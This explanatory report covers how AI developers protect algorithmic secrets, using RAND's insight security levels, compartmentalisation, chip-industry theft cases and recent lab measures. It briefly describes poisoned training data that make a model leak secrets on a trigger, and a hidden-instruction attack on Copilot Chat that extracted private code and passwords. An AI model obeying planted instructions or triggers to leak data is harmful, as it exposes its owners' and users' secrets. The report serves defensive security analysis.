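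| External surveillance | Someone outside uses a long-range camera or microphone, or a drone | None known |
| Shoulder surfing | Someone looks at another person's screen | Chen Li-ming photographed TSMC's screens, but with the engineers' help |
| Poisoned training data | Tampered data teach a company's model to leak secrets when it meets a trigger | None known |

(The count of six is a little arbitrary. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, reproduces the 2024 list, which does not include seduction, yet the 2026 study does not count seduction as new.)

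The experts worried most about human intelligence, which means getting secrets through people rather than computers. Methods include bribery, blackmail and planting a trained spy among the job applicants. Spies can also gather information from employees who say too much at a conference or a party without realising that anyone is collecting it. AI researchers may be especially vulnerable because their field values open discussion and they may not know which details their employer considers secret.

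Experts thought that even OC1 amateurs could use several of the methods, including finding exposed passwords and badly configured systems, deceiving staff, learning from former employees and tampering with software that the developer uses. In December 2022, for example, hackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a popular tool for building AI models, with a malicious one that took data from the computers that installed it. These methods mostly depend on the victim's mistakes and require little skill.

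The ratings describe what attackers could do. RAND did not count incidents, so a method with a high score may still be rare. The panel of 20 included only one AI researcher and one AI safety specialist, although many of the others were experienced in security. RAND writes that the full scores are in an appendix, but that appendix covers a different topic, and the scores do not seem to appear elsewhere in the report. Readers therefore cannot check how close the ratings were or how much the experts disagreed about a particular method.

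### The ranking and the chip cases

The chip cases support the experts' emphasis on people. Former employees took Samsung's and Micron's secrets to competitors, and TSMC engineers opened files for a friend. Some cases involved suppliers or borrowed passwords, which are also on RAND's list.

The chip cases provide much less evidence about careless talk. None of the well-documented thefts began with an engineer letting something slip in conversation, but such a leak leaves no record and is often not a crime, so it would hardly ever reach a court. The cases therefore can't show whether the experts are right that careless talk is a major risk. Tampered software is also absent from the known chip thefts despite its high scores, possibly because earlier thieves had easier methods or because nobody detected it.

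Hidden microphones seemed a similarly remote threat until October 2026, when federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the allegations. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. Security staff later found a second recorder in a bag with Alfozan's wallet and ID.

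Prosecutors have not proved any of this. A recorder in an executive's meeting room might pick up business plans more often than training methods, so the case is only weak evidence of an attempt to steal algorithmic secrets. If the dates are right, OpenAI found the recorder far sooner than most chipmakers discovered the thefts of their secrets.

### The five insight security levels

Each of RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, includes the measures from the levels below it and the measures for protecting weights at the same-numbered level. The last column is partly an inference from RAND's descriptions.

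| Level | Some of the measures it adds | Effect on daily research |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Test models kept off the public internet; software that detects attacks on laptops and servers | Hardly any |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; encrypted devices; security training; exit procedures for departing staff | Small; researchers sometimes have to ask for information |
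| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords; no personal devices or USB drives; limits on copying text and taking screenshots; background checks; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable; sharing between compartments needs approval |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; offline networks; searches at the exit; approval for travel and publications; reporting of relationships that create a risk | Large; remote access only from approved offices |
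| ISL5 | Isolated and shielded buildings; government-style clearance; separate suppliers for each compartment; possibly housing on site | Severe; no remote work, and staff in the most sensitive compartments cannot work in others |

A company can choose different levels for its weights and its methods. It might aim to protect its weights at WSL4 and its methods at ISL2 if it thinks thieves are more interested in the weights.

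ISL3's limits on copying text would have made Ding's method harder. ISL4's restriction on remote access would probably have prevented Ko Yi-ping from opening TSMC's files at home for Chen Li-ming to photograph.

Chipmakers already use parts of ISL3 and ISL4. SK Hynix bans USB drives, and TSMC collects phones at the factory entrance. Large companies can evidently work under such rules. However, fab engineers have always had to work on site, while AI researchers are used to working almost anywhere, so the same rules would change the researchers' jobs more. The rules also don't guarantee security, since both companies still lost secrets.

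One ISL4 measure, the canary trap, is meant to identify a leaker. The company gives people slightly different versions of a secret, such as a training recipe with one altered setting, and waits to see which version turns up elsewhere. A researcher could train a model with the wrong setting, so the company has to choose harmless changes.

### Dividing one training method

RAND considers compartmentalisation the central principle of protecting algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain it with an invented company where one team has developed a recipe for training models with much less computing power. A researcher on another team, which chooses the training data, needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data.

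Suppose an employee needs information about a training recipe to do her job. Without any compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, the company encrypts and logs the exchange, but she and any other employee can still open the full recipe. At ISL2, her manager asks the training team, which sends her a summary of how the results vary with the data, so she can do her job without learning the recipe.

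ISL3 formalizes this habit by having both teams work in compartments with codewords. A member of the training team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the company sends it through a logged channel. Monitoring software raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. At ISL4, two people have to approve the transfer, the recipient's copy carries a hidden mark, and her computer tracks any document she bases on it. At ISL5, she does not know who is on the training team. Two of its members prepare the summary in a separate building, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it to her team on a storage device.

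Dividing secrets into compartments makes it much less likely that all of them will be stolen. Suppose that 500 people can read everything and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of being a thief. The chance of at least one thief among them is about 39 per cent, and that thief can take everything. If the secrets are instead divided into five compartments of 100 people each, the chance that at least one compartment leaks is still about 39 per cent, but the chance that all five do is only about one in 130,000. This calculation assumes that thieves appear independently, so a spy agency that recruits someone in each compartment would have a much better chance of taking everything.

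Compartments are less useful for a one-sentence secret. It cannot be divided, so the company can only limit how many people know it. Even when a secret can be divided, someone has to understand how the parts fit together, as with a chip recipe. RAND acknowledges that confining people to a single compartment is particularly difficult in AI research, which often combines ideas from several areas. Senior researchers and executives are the most likely to know the whole method.

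### AI assistants that cross the divisions

AI coding assistants can unintentionally undo these divisions. A company may let its assistant search all its code so that the suggestions fit existing work. If a researcher in one compartment asks how to speed up a training run, the assistant may answer with a method from another compartment's code. The researcher learns the method without opening the restricted file, and the access log may record only that the assistant opened it.

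The problem is worse if the company has trained the assistant on its code, because the secret is then part of the assistant's weights and the company cannot easily limit which users can get it. Outsiders may be able to exploit assistants too. In 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat that used hidden instructions to extract code and passwords from private projects.

An AI assistant also helps a thief who does not know where to look, because he can ask it. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a court filing says that Alfozan used an AI tool for OpenAI's staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He also allegedly used it to learn which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

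Companies can reduce this risk by having the assistant check each user's permissions before it searches, and by keeping sensitive code out of the training data of any widely used assistant. RAND recommends reviewing such training data starting at ISL2. At ISL4, it also recommends banning assistants that send code to an outside company. That ban addresses leaks to outside companies, but an assistant running on the developer's own computers could still reveal one team's secrets to another.

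### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI introduced compartments of its own, which it calls tents. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported in 2025 that employees could work only on projects they had clearance for. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, staff could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that the company vetted staff more thoroughly and sped up its security work after DeepSeek released a rival model that January.

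The tents seem to have left large gaps in protection. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, whose report AsiaOne published, that the company kept most of its code in one shared repository. Anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. Staff had also kept much of their research documentation on GitHub and the chat service Slack.

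OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that its shared repository contains neither weights nor critical details of its models. Both accounts could be true if employees and management disagree about which details are critical. One of Reuters' sources said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August 2026.

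By November, OpenAI had closed off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles and had hired from the CIA, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Meta put its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic recruited people from US intelligence to watch for risks among its own staff. In its stock market filing, Anthropic says that people have applied for jobs there under false identities, and warns that states and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

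These measures resemble parts of ISL2 and ISL3, with a few physical controls from higher levels. No developer appears to have published an outside assessment of its ISL. It is also unclear whether the companies' AI tools stay within the new boundaries, which could matter more than physical controls such as turnstiles.

### Slower research and fewer warnings

Compartments slow research because people have to ask for information and wait for answers, and they sometimes repeat another team's work. If the rules slowed a developer's research by 10 per cent, it would be 2.4 months behind after two years. If better techniques halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, the developer would then need about 23 per cent more computing power than it would have without the delay. That is a substantial setback, but a theft that gave a rival a year's worth of new techniques could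 easily do more damage.

Individual developers may still choose speed over security. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. Nevo, who worked on both RAND studies, argues that market forces alone will not solve the problem. A developer that slows down bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with its country and the wider public.

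Secrecy can also keep safety findings from people who need them. A researcher who discovers that a training method makes models deceptive may have to describe the method to warn other developers. At ISL4 the researcher's company would review any paper before publication and might remove the details that make the warning useful. Companies could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance which safety findings they will share, and with whom.

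In early October 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported on a dispute over confidentiality. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the three as safety researchers and says the dismissals raised questions about independent testing. A company has good reason to enforce its rules on secrets, but outsiders may find it hard to judge a particular case when the evidence is confidential.

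Compartmentalisation and monitoring also make whistleblowing harder. Someone who sees only one compartment may not realise that the company is doing something dangerous. Employees who know that software records every document they open may also be afraid to collect evidence. RAND includes protection for whistleblowers at ISL2, but mainly for staff who report security problems inside the company. Since January 2026, California has protected some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. This protection will be more useful if the monitoring team cannot see whom an employee contacts to make a report.

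### Suspicion by national origin

Stricter vetting can easily become suspicion of people from particular countries. The best-known warning is the US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from late 2018 to February 2022. It aimed to counter Chinese espionage and intellectual property theft, but also pursued academics over undisclosed ties to China. According to an MIT Technology Review analysis cited by Fortune (2024), only a quarter of the charges led to convictions, and nearly 90 per cent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. Some defendants were in China and never came to trial, so the low conviction rate does not mean that everyone who wasn't convicted was innocent.

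According to the South China Morning Post, officials investigated at least 150 scientists and charged about two dozen. The Committee of 100 (2021), an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, reported that people of Asian heritage were twice as likely as others to be falsely accused in economic espionage cases. Only 3 per cent of those cases involved possible theft of trade secrets from academic institutions. The organisation campaigns against such profiling, but its figures are consistent with the fact that several prosecutions collapsed.

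The case against Xi Xiaoxing shows how such a mistake can happen. In May 2015, before the initiative began, armed agents arrested Xi, a physicist at Temple University. He had promised to keep confidential the design of a pocket heater, a device for making thin superconducting films, and prosecutors accused him of sending it to Chinese colleagues. They dropped the charges that September, after other physicists explained that his emails described a different device and were part of ordinary academic work. An algorithmic secret would be even easier to confuse with public research, because it may differ from a published method by only a sentence or two.

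The China Initiative may also have sent expertise to China. SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University, reports that departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 per cent after 2018, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. By 2022 at least 1,400 scientists of Chinese origin had left American institutions for mainland China, according to the South China Morning Post. Not all of this was due to the initiative, since Chinese universities had become more attractive and the pandemic disrupted many careers.

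Surveys give some evidence of why scientists of Chinese descent leave the United States. *Caught in the crossfire*, by Xie, Lin and colleagues, combined publication records with a survey of about 1,300 of these scientists. Sixty-one per cent had considered leaving and 45 per cent were avoiding applications for federal grants. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages could be too high. But each scientist who did leave took all their unwritten knowledge with them, which is more than many thefts obtain.

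AI developers would lose even more by driving such people away. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that about 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China. One of RAND's ISL5 measures would restrict the most sensitive secrets to people cleared by a single country, such as cleared US persons. A developer that applied this rule widely might lose many of the researchers who produce its secrets.

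Supporters of stricter vetting reply that the danger is real and that employers cannot ignore it for fear of giving offense. In 2020 Christopher Wray, then FBI director, argued that China's government did not follow the same rules of academic integrity as the United States, and accused it of using students to collect intellectual property. Governments can also threaten an employee's relatives at home, so even a loyal employee may be at risk because of where his family lives. Alfozan was allegedly in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. After his arrest, researchers cited in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for tighter controls on what employees can access.

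These are good arguments for vetting employees, but much weaker ones for vetting them by origin. Most of the engineers who leaked TSMC's and Samsung's secrets were working in their own countries, so a rule against foreigners would have missed them. Checks on conduct are more useful, and one might have exposed Ding's other company. An employer can ask every employee about outside jobs, foreign funding and pressure on relatives, and can offer help to those who report a threat. People will be more willing to report threats if they don't lose their jobs for it.

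RAND's experts agreed that insider risks were important and agreed on most of ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed about shielded rooms and other expensive physical protection, which most former intelligence staff considered essential against states and some cybersecurity specialists thought unnecessary or too costly. They also disagreed about measures that hurt productivity and company culture. Few denied that strong security was costly or that states were a serious threat, so the disagreement was over whether a particular secret was worth the disruption.

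Protection above ISL3 probably isn't worthwhile for most algorithmic secrets. A trick that competitors will discover within months does not justify restricting researchers' travel or moving them into sealed buildings. ISL4 makes more sense for the few methods that could give a long lead or help someone build a dangerous model, provided the developer can identify them early enough. ISL2 and much of ISL3 are cheap by comparison, and a developer that already lets AI agents search its code has good reason to start there.
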